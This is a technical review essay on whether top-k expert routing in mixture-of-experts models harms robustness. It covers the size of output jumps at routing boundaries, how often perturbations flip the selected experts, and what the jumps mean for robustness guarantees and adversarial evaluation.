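# Does top-k routing make mixture-of-experts models less robust?

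## What the claim says and what would test it

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few of them for any given input. A small extra network, the router (called the gate in older papers), scores the experts. Under top-k routing, the layer runs the k experts with the highest scores. Designers can therefore add experts, and so parameters, without adding much computation, because the layer still runs only k of them. A dense model applies all its parameters to every input, so it needs more computation as it grows. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built mixture-of-experts models with up to 137 billion parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a more recent open language model, has 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and runs 8. In a language model, each of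 these layers chooses experts separately for every token (a word or piece of a word).

A top-k router either uses an expert or leaves it out, so a tiny change in the input can replace one expert with another and make the layer's output jump. Many papers infer that top-k routing makes models less robust, which could mean less robust than a dense model or less robust than the same mixture-of-experts model with the jump removed. Only the second reading treats top-k routing as a cause, and it is harder to test.

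### The layer and its gate

For an input x and experts E₁, …, Eₙ, the layer computes a weighted sum:

f(x) = Σᵢ Gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

The weights Gᵢ(x) come from the router. In the form that Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, analyse, the router first gives each expert a linear score, zᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ. Call the set of the k highest-scoring experts Sₖ(x). Then

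Gᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x)) if expert i is in Sₖ(x), and Gᵢ(x) = 0 otherwise,

with the sum running over the selected experts only. An expert with weight zero need not run at all, which is where the saving comes from. Some models compute the weights over all experts first and then zero out the losers without rescaling the rest.

Suppose three experts score 2.00, 1.01 and 1.00, and k is 2. The layer runs the first two, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. A small change in the input then raises the third score to 1.02. The weights are still about 0.73 and 0.27, but the 0.27 now applies to the third expert instead of the second. The layer's output therefore changes abruptly unless those two experts would have produced similar outputs for this input.

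Such a change in the selected set is called an expert flip. Flips happen at the routing boundary, the set of inputs where the k-th and (k+1)-th highest scores are equal. Because the scores are linear, the boundary consists of flat pieces that divide the layer's input space into regions, and the same k experts run throughout each region. Within a region, the layer is a weighted sum of those experts' outputs and is as differentiable as the experts themselves, so any jumps in its output occur at the boundary.

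The routing margin, the difference between the k-th and (k+1)-th highest scores, measures how close an input is to a change in its selected experts. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) proves that the selected set cannot change as long as every score moves by less than half the margin. Even if the lowest selected score falls and the highest unselected score rises, their combined movement is too small to close the gap. However, in systems that cap how many tokens each expert can process, a token can still lose a selected expert that is full, even if the token's scores have not changed.

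### Two problems with one selection step

In *ReMoE*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2024) describe top-k routers as trained in a "discontinuous, non-differentiable way". Discontinuity and non-differentiability are different problems, but much of the literature treats them as one.

Non-differentiability is a problem for training because a network learns from gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a slight change in each parameter. In *ProbMoE*, Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026) write the derivative of the layer's output with respect to a router score as a sum of two terms. The first runs through the weights of the selected experts, and the router learns through this term when k is above 1. With a single expert and rescaled weights, the weight is always 1 and carries no gradient. The second term runs through the selection itself, and standard training drops it. Dropping it introduces no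 error where the selection is constant, since its derivative there is zero. But the gradient then contains no information about how an expert that narrowly missed being selected would have performed. Zhao and colleagues connect this to unstable training and to routers that keep favouring the same experts.

The robustness worry is that a trained model's output could be discontinuous in its input, so that a slight change to the input makes the output jump even though the parameters are fixed.

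A method can solve the gradient problem in training without removing the jumps from the deployed model. ProbMoE samples sets of experts during training and passes gradients through each expert's probability of selection, but at inference it takes the most probable set. Under its probability model, that set is the k experts with the highest scores, so the output still jumps as it does with ordinary top-k routing. A router can also avoid jumps without having a derivative everywhere. ReMoE replaces top-k with a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative scores and the score itself for positive ones. The ReLU's output does not jump, but it has a kink at zero, where strictly speaking it has no derivative. A gate that is not continuous, however, has no gradient at certain inputs, as *DSelect-k* (2021) notes.

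Claims about training and claims about robustness need separate evidence, because a gate that trains better does not show that the model withstands perturbation better. Wang and colleagues illustrate the jump with two experts and k = 1. When the router weights change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the gate's output jumps from (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.51). A small change in the input could have the same effect, but in their example the cause is a small update to the model's parameters, and what jumps is the training loss. Zhuang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LD-MoLE*, also argue from a jump at the k-th largest score to an abrupt change in the gradient, which they consider an obstacle to training.

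Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens*, make a related inference that goes beyond their evidence. They observed that up to 33% of tokens still switched experts in the last epoch of training, and they say this instability leads to non-robustness because small input perturbations can change the route. But those switches happened because the parameters changed while the inputs stayed fixed, whereas a test-time perturbation changes the input and leaves the parameters fixed.

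### From a remark to a stated risk

The worry dates to 2017, when Shazeer and colleagues wrote that keeping only the top k scores "creates some theoretically scary discontinuities" in the gate's output, and added that they had "not yet observed this to be a problem in practice". They had measured quality and speed in language modelling and machine translation. They also added random noise to the scores before selection, mainly to spread the load across experts. As a side effect, an input near a routing boundary goes sometimes to one expert and sometimes to another during training, so both are trained on it.

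Later papers tend to keep the first half of the remark. Wang and colleagues and Zhuang and colleagues both cite the 2017 paper for the claim that top-k routing limits performance and scalability. In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), a master's thesis at Imperial College London, Li calls deterministic routing inherently brittle and warns that one routing error in an early layer can set off "a cascading failure" in the layers above. In *Divided We Fall* (2025), Meymani and Razavi-Far chose a gate that gives weight to every expert, partly to avoid "brittle decision boundaries associated with hard routing". Tran Huu and colleagues describe inputs near a boundary as unstable because tiny perturbations can change which experts are active.

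Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) also warned, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, that a small change in the input may select a very different expert, but they treated the effect on robustness as an open question to settle by theory and experiment.

### Which kind of robustness

Robustness is always robustness to a particular kind of change, and the papers on routing test at least four kinds. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make the model err. Random noise and corruptions, such as blur or compression in images, are not chosen to cause errors. Under distribution shift, the inputs are unaltered but come from a different source than the training data, such as new photographs of the same kinds of object. Rounding error is the smallest of the four. Computers add numbers with finite precision, so the result depends slightly on the order of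 addition, and the same model can compute slightly different router scores for the same text on two software systems. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that these differences are enough to change which experts the router selects when their scores are nearly tied.

A result for one kind of robustness may not carry over to another. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often gave little or no robustness to natural shifts. Results may also differ for mixture-of-experts models because each kind of change affects routing differently. An attacker can search for the routing boundary, random noise reaches it only by chance, and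 a new kind of input may lie far from the inputs the router was trained on.

Taori and colleagues also show why accuracy on perturbed inputs is a poor measure of robustness by itself. Suppose one model scores 80% on clean inputs and 75% on shifted ones, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted inputs, but its robustness gap, the drop in accuracy from clean to perturbed inputs, is 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. A new router that improves a model's accuracy everywhere will also raise its accuracy under attack, and the router's designers may report that gain as robustness.

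For adversarial perturbations the standard tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define the target as the highest loss an attacker can reach with a perturbation δ from an allowed set, typically all δ that change no pixel by more than ε. PGD looks for that maximum step by step:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

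At each step, PGD computes the gradient of the loss L for the true label y, moves every input coordinate by α in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies Π, which pulls the result back inside the allowed set. PGD has become the usual benchmark for defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). Mądry and colleagues found that runs from many random starting points ended at similar losses, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would do no better, though they allowed that isolated points of higher loss might exist. In a top-k model, the gradient describes only the current region and does not show how large the jump at its edge is.

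The Lipschitz constant measures a function's sensitivity without reference to any attack. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, so a perturbation changes the output of a function with constant L by at most L times the perturbation's size. A top-k layer has no finite constant if its experts give different outputs at a routing boundary, because as two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary approach each other, the difference between the inputs goes to zero but the difference between their outputs does not.

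Top-k routing can make a model's output jump, which leaves the model without a finite Lipschitz constant, but this alone doesn't show that the model is less robust in practice. The constant depends on the worst pair of inputs anywhere, including inputs far from any real ones. Every classifier, including dense ones, also has a jump where it turns continuous scores into a single label. And a continuous function with a finite Lipschitz constant can change by the same amount over a distance much shorter than ε, so an attacker who can move the input by ε can cause the same change in output.

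### Four questions

Whether top-k routing harms robustness therefore depends on several quantities that have to be measured separately. The first is the size of the jump in output when the router swaps experts, which depends on how much weight those experts carry and how much their outputs differ. If experts that tie for the last of the k places produce mostly similar outputs, the discontinuity still exists but is harmless.

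The next question is how often perturbations of a given size cause flips. This depends on how many real inputs have margins small enough for the perturbation to overcome. The boundary has zero volume, so a randomly drawn input almost never lies exactly on it, but many inputs could still lie close to it. Tran Huu and colleagues give the example of the rational numbers, which have zero total length on the number line although every point of the line is arbitrarily close to one.

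It also matters how much a flip harms the model's final answer. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) separates noise that leaves inputs with the correct expert from noise that sends them to the wrong one. In its theoretical model, specialised experts can help in the first case and hurt in the second. In a trained network, one can measure the harm with route replay, which forces the model to use expert selections recorded from another run, and any damage that then disappears came through the routing.

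*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test in which the perturbation was quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision. At 4 bits, 40 to 57% of the expert selections (one per layer and text position) changed, yet restoring the original router scores removed only 7 to 15% of the changes in the model's decisions. At 8 bits, a much milder perturbation, restoring the scores removed 48 to 66%, though exact ties in the router's low-precision arithmetic may account for part of that. Restoring the scores also restores the experts' weights, so these percentages include slightly more than the effect of the changed selections.

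The last question is whether removing the discontinuity shrinks the robustness gap. This tests the claim directly, because the claim could be false even if jumps are large and flips are frequent and harmful. A model with continuous routing (any rule under which the output has no jumps) might change its output just as much under the perturbations an attacker can make. The test needs clean and perturbed results from two models that match in size, data, training and computation, one with top-k routing and one with continuous routing.

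Tran Huu and colleagues came close to this test by comparing a small top-k language model with a version smoothed around the routing boundaries. They report perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The top-k model went from 35.52 on clean test text to 44.18 on an attacked version, and the smoothed model went from 34.35 to 42.85. The smoothed model was better by 1.33 on attacked text, but it was already better by 1.17 on clean text. The attack raised perplexity by 8.66 for the top-k model and 8.50 for the smoothed one, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The smoothed model also used half an expert more on average, so the two models were not exactly matched.

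Comparing a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model cannot replace this test, because the two differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the jump. Puigcerver and colleagues found mixture-of-experts image classifiers more robust to attack than dense models that used the same amount of compute, even though the attacks often changed the routes. But the mixture-of-experts models also had more parameters, and the paper starts from a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke that allows larger models to be less sensitive. The extra capacity may therefore have outweighed harm from the jump. If the dense models had been more robust, the result would have been just as ambiguous, because each expert trains on only part of the data, which could also reduce robustness. The dense comparison may still be the one that matters to somebody choosing which model to deploy.

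Comparisons between mixture-of-experts models can have the same flaw. Meymani and Razavi-Far report that their soft-gated system beats two earlier defences that use hard routing. Their system also pre-trains its experts separately, runs all nine, and varies the strength of the attacks during training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement, if any, comes from the soft gate.

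## How large the output jump is at a routing boundary

When two experts tie for the last place in the selection, their equal scores determine how much weight moves from one to the other if they swap. The size of the jump also depends on how much their outputs differ.

### Deriving the jump

When exactly two experts, i and j, tie for the last of the k places, the input lies on a routing boundary, and the router selects i on one side and j on the other. More than two experts can tie only where several flat pieces of the boundary meet. Tran Huu and colleagues prove that an input moving by Brownian motion first hits the boundary at a two-way tie with probability one.

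The other k − 1 selected experts are the same on both sides. If the gate renormalises over the selected experts, those k − 1 experts also keep their weights, because zᵢ(x) = zⱼ(x) at the tie and swapping i for j leaves the sum in the denominator unchanged. Their outputs don't jump either, because each expert is a continuous function. Subtracting the output on one side from the output on the other therefore leaves

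jump = g · (Eᵢ(x) − Eⱼ(x)),

where g is the weight of the k-th expert. Since g is the smallest of k weights that sum to 1, it is at most 1/k, which is 0.5 for a model that runs two experts and 0.125 for one that runs eight. It gets close to that limit only when all the selected experts have nearly the same score.

In the earlier example with k = 2, let the scores be 2, 1 and just under 1. Then g = e/(e² + e) ≈ 0.27. Suppose the top expert returns 3 and the two tied experts return +1 and −1. The output is 0.73 × 3 + 0.27 = 2.46 on one side of the boundary and 0.73 × 3 − 0.27 = 1.92 on the other, a jump of about 0.54. If the tied experts had returned 1 and 0.9, the jump would have been about 0.027.

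The formula also holds for models that don't rescale the weights after dropping the unselected experts, such as the top-k baseline of Wang and colleagues. In these models, g is the tied expert's share among all the experts. At least k + 1 experts have a share at least as large as g, so g is at most 1/(k + 1). In the example, g falls to 0.21 and the jump to 0.42.

This choice matters most for top-1 routing. With rescaling, or with no gate weight, the selected expert has weight 1 and the output jumps by the full difference Eᵢ(x) − Eⱼ(x). Puigcerver and colleagues define sparse routing this way in their theory. With gate weighting and no rescaling, the weight at a tie is at most one half, and it can be much lower when there are many experts.

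Residual connections and shared experts, both common in these models, can make the jump smaller relative to the total output without changing its absolute size. A residual connection adds the layer's input to its output. If that input is 10 in the example, the sum drops from 12.46 to 11.92, a change of about 4% instead of 22%. A shared expert, which runs on every token regardless of routing, adds another term that is continuous at the boundary. The relative size is often what matters, because transformers usually normalise this sum before the next sub-layer uses it. However, a shared expert can also cancel part of the sum, which makes the jump relatively larger.

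Gemma4 is an exception to the simple formula. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model normalises the mixture after summing the experts. Swapping one expert for another can change the length of the sum, so the normalisation also rescales the contributions of the experts that stayed selected.

### How much tied experts differ

If two expert outputs have the same length r and cosine similarity c (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular), the distance between them is r√(2(1 − c)). Perpendicular outputs are 1.41r apart, and outputs with similarity 0.8 are 0.63r apart.

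*A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured these similarities by feeding each layer's input from a normal run to every expert in that layer, selected or not. In DeepSeekMoE, which has 64 routed experts and two shared ones, most similarities were around zero, except in the last layer. They were higher in Mixtral 8x7B, often above 0.8 in the last two layers. In Grok-1 they stayed high for every token of a short test phrase, perhaps because each of its eight experts is large enough to learn broad knowledge. *FastMMoE* (2025) reports similarities close to zero in most layers of InternVL3.5, a vision-language model. It also notes that vectors with 2,048 dimensions can look unrelated by chance, and that the similarities rose to between 0.05 and 0.14 after dimensionality reduction. These higher values don't make the jump in the layer's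 output any smaller, though later layers may react to only part of it.

When expert outputs are nearly perpendicular, the jump shrinks more slowly than 1/k relative to the mixture's output. Suppose k experts return perpendicular outputs of length r with equal weights. The jump is then 1.41r/k, but averaging also shortens the mixture to r/√k. The jump is therefore √(2/k) times the length of the mixture, which makes it as long as the mixture for k = 2 and half as long for k = 8.

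These similarities are averages over many pairs of experts, but the jump depends on the two experts that tie at the boundary. Those two may differ less than the average suggests. Lo and colleagues found that the experts selected in Mixtral tend to resemble each other more than the rest do, and an expert that narrowly misses selection may resemble them too. They also found that the routers of Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE tend to pick experts with longer output vectors, so r for the tied pair may differ from the average over all experts.

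Methods that train experts to specialise can enlarge the jump. Qiao and Mahdavi (2026), in *Collaboration through Diversity and Specialization via Orthogonality for Improved LoRA-based MoE*, penalise similarity between the outputs of LoRA experts, which are small trainable additions to a frozen model, to keep the experts from duplicating each other. They prove that if every output has at least length z and the outputs are close enough to perpendicular, changing the routing weights changes the mixture by at least a fixed multiple of the change in weights. When two experts swap at a tie, one weight falls by g and another rises by g, so this result gives a minimum size for the jump. For exactly perpendicular outputs, the minimum is 1.41·g·z times the constant that scales the additions. The frozen part of the layer is continuous, so it dilutes this jump as a shared expert would.

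The jump may be smaller in designs with many small experts. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) compares models with 8 to 64 experts and the same total and active size. Near-ties rose from 2.7% of routing decisions early in training to 23.3%. Changing how the training run was split across processors left 68% of decisions different at the end with 8 experts, and essentially all of them with 32 or 64. Yet the outputs of the two runs did not differ more as the number of experts grew, and the paper concludes that many small experts are largely interchangeable. This suggests a smaller jump but does not measure it, because the two runs ended with different parameters, so an expert in one may do a different job from the same-numbered expert in the other.

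### Jumps in trained models

An expert flip at a routing boundary always replaces the lowest-weighted of the selected experts. *SiftMoE* (2026), which substitutes experts to save energy, derives an upper bound on how much a substitution changes a layer's output, and concludes that the change is small when the replaced expert has a small gate weight. The change also depends on how much the two experts' outputs differ, which can't be known exactly without running both.

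*Mixture of Cache-Conditional Experts for Efficient Mobile Device Inference* (2024) reports a cruder test on four language models, which replaced the expert at a given rank with a random one. Replacing the top expert severely damaged performance, and replacing the second caused noticeable damage. In the models with many small experts, replacing the third or a lower one had very little effect. A real routing flip replaces the lowest-ranked selected expert, which is the second in Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5-MoE, the fourth in Qwen1.5-MoE, and the sixth in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The random substitute is probably a worse match than the next-ranked expert that a real flip would select.

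Tran Huu and colleagues plotted the jump in a small image model that runs four of the 32 experts in each layer. They moved an input along a line perpendicular to a routing boundary and recorded one coordinate of the layer's output. As they shrank the step across the boundary, the output difference levelled off at a clearly non-zero value. However, they had searched thousands of random inputs for a boundary with a large gap, so the plots show that large jumps exist in a trained model but give little evidence of how large a typical jump is.

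Better evidence on typical size comes from Xu and colleagues, who split any change along a path into a smooth part and jumps. If f(t) is the model's output at point t of a path from 0 to 1, and the path crosses routing boundaries at τ₁, …, τ_J, then

f(1) − f(0) = ∫₀¹ f′(t) dt + Σⱼ [f(τⱼ⁺) − f(τⱼ⁻)].

The integral is the total smooth change between boundaries, and each bracketed term is the jump at one boundary. A method that samples only derivatives converges to the integral as the sampling gets denser, so it omits the jumps. Its remaining error therefore estimates the net jump.

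Their path gradually replaced the output of a selected expert with that of an unselected one, leaving the input unchanged. It did this at up to three layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B or Gemma4-26B-A4B while the model answered multiple-choice questions. The experiment measured the difference in logits (scores before conversion to probabilities) between the reference answer and its strongest competitor. For replacements at two or three layers, a prediction from first and second derivatives at five points had a mean error of 0.057 on Qwen3.6 and 0.115 on Gemma4. With twenty points, the errors were 0.057 and 0.113. With the expert selections in the other layers held fixed, the five-point errors fell to 0.0002 and 0.0014 on a larger set of such replacements.

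The net jump was thus about 0.06 logits on Qwen3.6 and 0.11 on Gemma4, which multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 1.06 and 1.12. These jumps are roughly half and a quarter of the average total effect, which was 0.11 and 0.40 logits. But they are small for a change that altered the selected experts in about three further layers on Qwen3.6 and two on Gemma4. Xu and colleagues point out that different experts may produce similar outputs, or that their effects may cancel later in the model. Some questions may also have much larger jumps than the average, and an attacker would look for those.

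### Steep changes without a jump

Puigcerver and colleagues analyse a mixture in which every expert runs and the weights pᵢ(x) are a softmax of linear scores sᵢ·x, so the output has no jumps. Their Lemma 1 limits how fast it can change. By the product rule, the derivative of pᵢfᵢ has one part from the expert and one from its weight, and the derivative of the weight is pᵢ(sᵢ − s̄), where s̄ is the average of the router vectors weighted by p. If expert i has Lipschitz constant Lᵢ, then

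‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ Σᵢ pᵢ(x) Lᵢ + ‖Σᵢ pᵢ(x) fᵢ(x) (sᵢ − s̄(x))‖.

The sum over Lᵢ is the sensitivity of the experts themselves, and the other term is the sensitivity that routing adds. With two experts, the routing term becomes p₁p₂‖(f₁ − f₂)(s₁ − s₂)‖. It is zero when one expert has all the weight and reaches ¼‖(f₁ − f₂)(s₁ − s₂)‖ when the weights are equal. The lemma gives an upper bound, so the actual sensitivity may be lower.

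Disagreement between the experts at the boundary therefore matters under both kinds of routing, since f₁ − f₂ appears in the soft mixture's limit just as Eᵢ − Eⱼ appears in the jump. The soft mixture's limit also contains s₁ − s₂, which measures how quickly the router shifts from one expert to the other, but the jump formula has no such factor. *L2R* (Yang, Togo and colleagues, 2026) uses a new scoring function to make the router's scores change more slowly. This can alter how far an input must move to reach a boundary, but it cannot remove the jump if the layer still picks the top k.

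*Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) gives an example in which the soft mixture is far steadier than top-1 routing. Two experts return +1 and −1, and their weights differ by ½θ² sin(x/θ), where θ is a parameter of the gate. The paper uses the example to study changes in θ, but it also applies to changes in x. With θ = 0.1, the soft mixture's output stays between −0.005 and 0.005. If top-1 routing gives the selected expert a weight of 1, the output switches between +1 and −1 each time the sine changes sign.

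The soft mixture does so well there because its weights stay close to equal, which continuity alone doesn't ensure. If the same two experts have softmax weights at temperature T, where the scores are divided by T before the softmax, the output is tanh(d/(2T)), with d the difference between the scores. At T = 0.01, moving d from −0.05 to 0.05 takes the output from about −0.99 to 0.99 without any jump. The table gives the total change in output for this move and for one a hundred times smaller.

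| Routing | d from −0.0005 to 0.0005 | d from −0.05 to 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-1, weight 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Softmax, T = 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.97 |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

Against the larger move, the continuous router at T = 0.01 is practically no better than the discontinuous one. Continuity guarantees only that the change in output goes to zero as the perturbation does, but an attacker or a noisy camera makes perturbations of finite size. Whether a continuous router helps depends on how wide its transition between experts is relative to the score change the perturbation can cause.

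### What the jump does to guarantees

Even a tiny jump, however, is a problem for proofs of robustness. Suppose a classifier's score for its chosen label leads the runner-up by m, and this lead has Lipschitz constant L as a function of the input. Then no perturbation smaller than m/L can change the label. If the lead jumps anywhere, L is infinite and the guaranteed distance m/L is zero. This is true even if the jump is 0.001 and the lead is 5, where the jump alone could not change the label.

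Other guarantees are still possible. Inside a region where the selected experts stay the same, the layer can have a finite Lipschitz constant, and the routing margin gives a distance within which the selection cannot change. A proof can also allow for boundary crossings by bounding the smooth change and the jumps separately. If a perturbation of size δ crosses at most N boundaries, the lead changes by at most Lδ + NJ, where L is now the largest constant within any region and J is the largest jump. With L = 2, δ = 0.5, three crossings and jumps of at most 0.1, the lead changes by at most 1.3, so a label with a larger lead cannot change. For a single layer with linear scores, N is finite because two scores can tie at most once along a straight line unless they are equal all along it. In a deep network, the earlier layers bend the path, and N and J become much harder to bound.

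Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *CertMoE* that routing also undermines randomised smoothing, a method that does not rely on a Lipschitz constant for the model. For text, it classifies many copies of a sentence, each with random words masked, and takes a majority vote. It then certifies that changing up to some number of words cannot alter the vote. Standard attacks broke 33 to 39% of the certificates that two existing methods issued for three mixture-of-experts language models on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

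The main experiments include no dense model, so they can't show that routing caused the certificate violations. The paper attributes the violations to certifiers that assume a fixed path of computation. But a changed word can affect only the copies of the text in which it stays visible, which limits how much the vote can change for any function from text to labels, including one with a router. The certificates also depend on a constant estimated by sampling, and too low an estimate could invalidate them for a dense model as well.

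CertMoE's own certificates also require the most-used experts in each layer to stay within a fixed pool. When the pool contained only the originally selected experts, the method certified no inputs on Qwen1.5-MoE. With a pool of 12 of the 60 experts, it certified 64% of inputs, and attacks broke 6% of those certificates. Attacks broke 33% of the existing method's certificates, which covered 94% of inputs. Some of CertMoE's improvement may come from not certifying the harder inputs. With a pool of 36 experts, attacks broke 48% of its certificates.

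## How often a perturbation changes the selected experts

How often a perturbation changes the selected experts depends on how close the inputs are to a routing boundary and how far the perturbation moves them towards it.

### How much of the input space lies near a tie

Tran Huu and colleagues sort the points of the boundary by how many experts tie there. A point has order n if n + 1 scores tie at the threshold between selected and unselected experts, so a two-way tie has order 1 and a three-way tie has order 2. Each further expert in the tie adds an equation that the input must satisfy, so points of order n lie on flat pieces with n fewer dimensions than the input space.

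For example, with three experts, k = 2 and an input with two coordinates, the boundary consists of three rays that meet at the point where all three scores are equal. In a disc of radius R around that point, about 1.9% of the area lies within 0.01R of a ray, but only 0.01% lies within 0.01R of the three-way tie. Tran Huu and colleagues prove that, in general, the share of a ball of radius R that lies within ε of an order-n point is at most a constant times (ε/R)ⁿ, plus smaller terms. So when ε is small enough, nearly all inputs within ε of the boundary are close to a simple tie.

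The constant is large in realistic models because it grows with the number of input coordinates and the number of expert pairs. About 1.3% of a disc lies within 0.01R of a single flat boundary through its centre, compared with about 35% of a ball in 2,048 dimensions. With 64 experts, there are 2,016 pairs, and the bound for simple ties exceeds 100% once ε is above about R/73,000. The true share is lower, since a tie between two experts is part of the boundary only where they hold the k-th and (k+1)-th places. The theorem ranks the kinds of tie but doesn't show whether near-ties are common or rare.

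It also measures volume rather than how inputs are distributed. Tran Huu and colleagues infer that inputs are more likely to lie near lower-order discontinuities, which follows if inputs are spread evenly through the ball, but the inputs to a trained router are not. Training shapes both the router and the vectors that reach it, so it could move tokens away from the boundaries or towards them, and finding out which requires measurement.

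### Random paths

In the second half of their theory, Tran Huu and colleagues model a randomly drifting input as Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, starting inside a region where the selected experts are fixed. The path almost surely leaves the region through a simple tie between two experts, not a three-way tie. This is because a three-way tie is a single point when the motion is projected onto the two directions that matter, and a random path in a plane will eventually cross a line but almost surely never hit a particular point.

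How soon the path leaves depends on the distance to the nearest boundary. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, that distance is the smallest value of

(zᵢ(x) − zⱼ(x)) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

over all pairs of a selected expert i and an unselected expert j, where z is a router score and w the vector that produces it. Dividing by the strength of the noise gives r_min. If τ is the time at which the path first leaves the region and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

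P(τ ≤ t) ≥ 2(1 − Φ(r_min/√t)).

With r_min = 1, the probability of a flip is at least 5% by t = 0.25, 32% by t = 1, 62% by t = 4 and 92% by t = 100. The factor of 2 appears because, by symmetry, only half of the paths that have touched the nearest boundary by time t are beyond it at time t. These are lower bounds because a path may cross another boundary first.

Most experiments add noise once and measure only where the input ends up. This excludes paths that crossed the boundary and came back, so the corresponding minimum is half as large, or 16% at t = 1.

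As t grows, the bound approaches 1, so the path is certain to meet a boundary eventually, mostly because unlimited time lets it move unlimited distances. The same paper also limits the time a path spends near ties. For noise of unit strength, the expected time within ε of one flat boundary up to time T is at most about 1.6ε√T. With ε = 0.1 and T = 100, the path is expected to spend at most about 1.6% of its time there.

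Tran Huu and colleagues introduce the random path as a model of several things, including an adversary who makes small random updates. But they acknowledge in their conclusion that adversarial or structured perturbations may not behave like diffusion.

### Why direction matters

A random perturbation of length ε in a D-dimensional space spreads that length over all D directions, so it typically moves the input by only ε/√D along the direction that leads straight to a given boundary. An attacker who knows that direction can move the input the full ε along it.

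For a router input with 2,048 coordinates, √D is about 45. Suppose the nearest boundary is at distance 1. Random noise of length 10 then typically moves the input about 0.22 toward or away from that boundary, and the chance of crossing it is about 3 in a million. A router that picks 8 of 64 experts has 448 boundaries, one for each pair of a selected and an unselected expert. Even if all of them were at distance 1, the chance of crossing any would be about 0.1%. An attacker could cross the nearest boundary with a perturbation of length 1, while random noise would need a length of about 45 to have a 16% chance of crossing it.

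A low flip rate under random noise is therefore weak evidence about attacks. The factor of √D is the most an attacker could gain at a single router, and real attackers usually gain less. They change pixels or words, and the earlier layers determine how those changes affect the router's input. The same altered image also affects every patch and layer at once, and a change that moves one patch toward a routing boundary in one layer may not do the same for other patches or in other layers.

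### Routing margins in trained models

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* provides the most direct evidence on how close real inputs come to the boundary. It covers two language models that select 8 experts per token, OLMoE-1B-7B from a pool of 64 and Qwen3-30B-A3B from a pool of 128. Across the models and several kinds of text, the median routing margin was between 0.047 and 0.078 nats, and 62 to 79% of routing decisions had a margin below 0.1 nats.

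A nat here is one unit of router score. The gate exponentiates the scores, so a margin of 0.047 means the eighth expert would get about 5% more weight than the ninth, and a margin of 0.078 means about 8% more. For most tokens, then, the eighth expert scores only slightly higher than the ninth.

Much of this closeness may come from having many experts. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the average gap between the second and third highest of 8 experts would be 0.38. The gap between the eighth and ninth would be about 0.08 with 64 experts and 0.06 with 128. A perturbation should therefore change the selected experts more often in designs with many small experts than in older designs with a few large ones, although each swapped expert also tends to carry less weight.

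Whether a margin of 0.06 is small depends on how much the perturbation moves the scores. The eighth and ninth experts swap ranks about 8% of the time if it shifts each score independently by about 0.03, and about a third of the time if it shifts each by about 0.1.

Converting a margin into a distance also requires the router's weights. Suppose the router input has 2,048 coordinates of typical size 1, so its length is about 45, and the difference between the two experts' router vectors has length 1.4. A margin of 0.06 is then a distance of about 0.04, or 0.1% of the input's length. Random noise would have to be about 4% as long as the input to move it that far in the direction that closes the margin. These figures are illustrative, but they show how an attacker who chooses the direction can cross a margin with a much smaller perturbation than random noise would need.

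Rounding limits the precision of these margins. The routers ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values are 0.031 apart between 4 and 8, and 0.0625 apart between 8 and 16. These gaps are about as large as the median margin, so some of the recorded near-ties may be exact ties, in which the software's tie-breaking rule picks the expert. Higher precision would separate some of these pairs, but their true margins would still be small.

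### Measuring overlap under noise

Margins measure the distance to the boundary, but not how often a perturbation changes the selected experts. To measure that, Li added random noise inside a model and compared the experts selected with and without it. Li and Wicker (2026) extended the test from one model to three in *Variational Routing*.

The original test used Granite-3.1 3B, a language model from IBM with 32 mixture-of-experts layers that each run 8 of 40 experts. Li first fine-tuned it on multiple-choice science questions. Li then added noise to one layer at a time, just before the attention step that precedes the router, so that disturbances from earlier layers could not build up. The noise was Gaussian and independent for each coordinate of a token's vector. Its standard deviation was γ times the average length of the token vectors, with γ between 0.001 and 0.05.

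Both works measure the overlap between the two selections by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. A value of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they share no experts. If a top-8 router swaps one expert, 7 are in both sets and 9 are in at least one, so the similarity is 7/9, or 0.78. For a top-2 router, one swap gives 1/3.

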